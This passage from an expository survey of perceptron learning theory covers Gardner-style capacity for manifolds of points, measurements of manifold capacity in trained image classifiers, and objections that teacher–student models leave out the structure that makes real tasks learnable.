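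In one experiment, a student with 30 independent inputs, each with a two-peaked distribution, learned a noisy linear rule from 50 examples. With the squared loss, the Gaussian prediction for its error was correct even though its output was visibly non-Gaussian. Mixing in some absolute-value loss made the prediction wrong. Agreement on the squared error, as in the tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, is therefore not evidence that w·x is Gaussian.

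### Capacity for clouds of points

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extends Gardner's calculation to clouds of points, called manifolds, such as photographs of one dog from many angles. Each manifold has a random label, and a perceptron must give that label to every point in it. The manifold capacity is the largest number of manifolds per input dimension that a perceptron can typically separate.

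The entropy term is the same as in Gardner's calculation. In the energy term, a cloud that extends in D directions around its centre has D + 1 Gaussian fields, one for the centre and one for each direction. As in the replica-symmetric calculation for committee machines, the inverse of the capacity is the average squared distance that the fields must move. Here they must move far enough to put the whole cloud on the correct side of the decision boundary. For a single point, this average is ½, which gives Gardner's capacity of 2.

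At the other extreme, a cloud may extend without limit in its D directions. The perceptron can then classify it consistently only if w is perpendicular to all of these directions, so D fields must move to zero, each with a mean squared shift of 1. The capacity falls to 1/(D + ½), which is 2/3 for infinitely long lines (D = 1).

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measured manifold capacity in trained networks. They recorded the last-layer activity of image classifiers on test images and treated the activity patterns for each class as one cloud. A version of the capacity formula applies directly to these clouds. It averages over random labels and random Gaussian directions, so the activity itself does not have to be Gaussian. Another way to estimate the capacity is to project the clouds onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until a perceptron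 can no longer separate them.

They also summarised each set of clouds by an effective radius R, relative to the distance of the centres from the origin, and an effective dimension D. The capacity is then roughly

(1 + 1/R²)/D.

With D = 10, reducing R from 1 to 0.5 raises the capacity from 0.2 to 0.5.

Chou and colleagues trained networks, including the standard image classifiers VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with a setting that controls how much their internal features change. Test accuracy rose even when the features barely changed, but capacity rose more when the network learned new features. This increase tracked the amount of feature learning better than conventional measures did. The experiments support using the formula to measure how well a network separates its classes, but they do not test a predicted learning curve. The capacity also refers to random groupings of the classes, not to accuracy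 on any particular task.

### What a teacher network leaves out

A more basic objection is that teacher–student models omit whatever makes real tasks learnable. A perceptron with 784 independent inputs needs about 9,800 examples to reach an error of 5% under Gibbs learning. If the task had only 14 inputs, the same formula would give about 175, although the formula is only a rough approximation for so few inputs. A theory that treats every pixel as independent could therefore badly overestimate how much data a task requires. Urbanczik himself called a perceptron teacher "a rather unrealistic assumption".

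The hidden manifold model partly addresses this objection by making the labels depend on fewer coordinates. It still assumes that these coordinates are Gaussian, that their number grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and that a network of known form turns them into labels. Using measured covariances removes the need to guess the inputs' structure, but so far this gives reliable learning curves mainly for squared errors.

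Martin and Mahoney defend a more modest use of the theory, which is to predict the qualitative behavior of deep networks, such as abrupt changes in error as the amount or quality of data varies. They concede that the theory often needs strong assumptions about the data and that practical networks have many more settings than the models do. Qualitative predictions are harder to refute than a numerical curve, so agreement with them is weaker evidence.

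Goldt and colleagues separated the effect of the inputs from that of the labels experimentally. They trained 100 two-layer networks from different starting weights for a single pass through the CIFAR10 training images, then recorded how often each image was classified correctly. Some images were almost always classified correctly and others almost always incorrectly. No such easy and hard examples appeared when a teacher labelled independent Gaussian inputs. They did appear for inputs from the hidden manifold, even when the teacher acted directly on these inputs instead of on the hidden coordinates. With random labels, they disappeared for every kind of input, including the CIFAR10 images.
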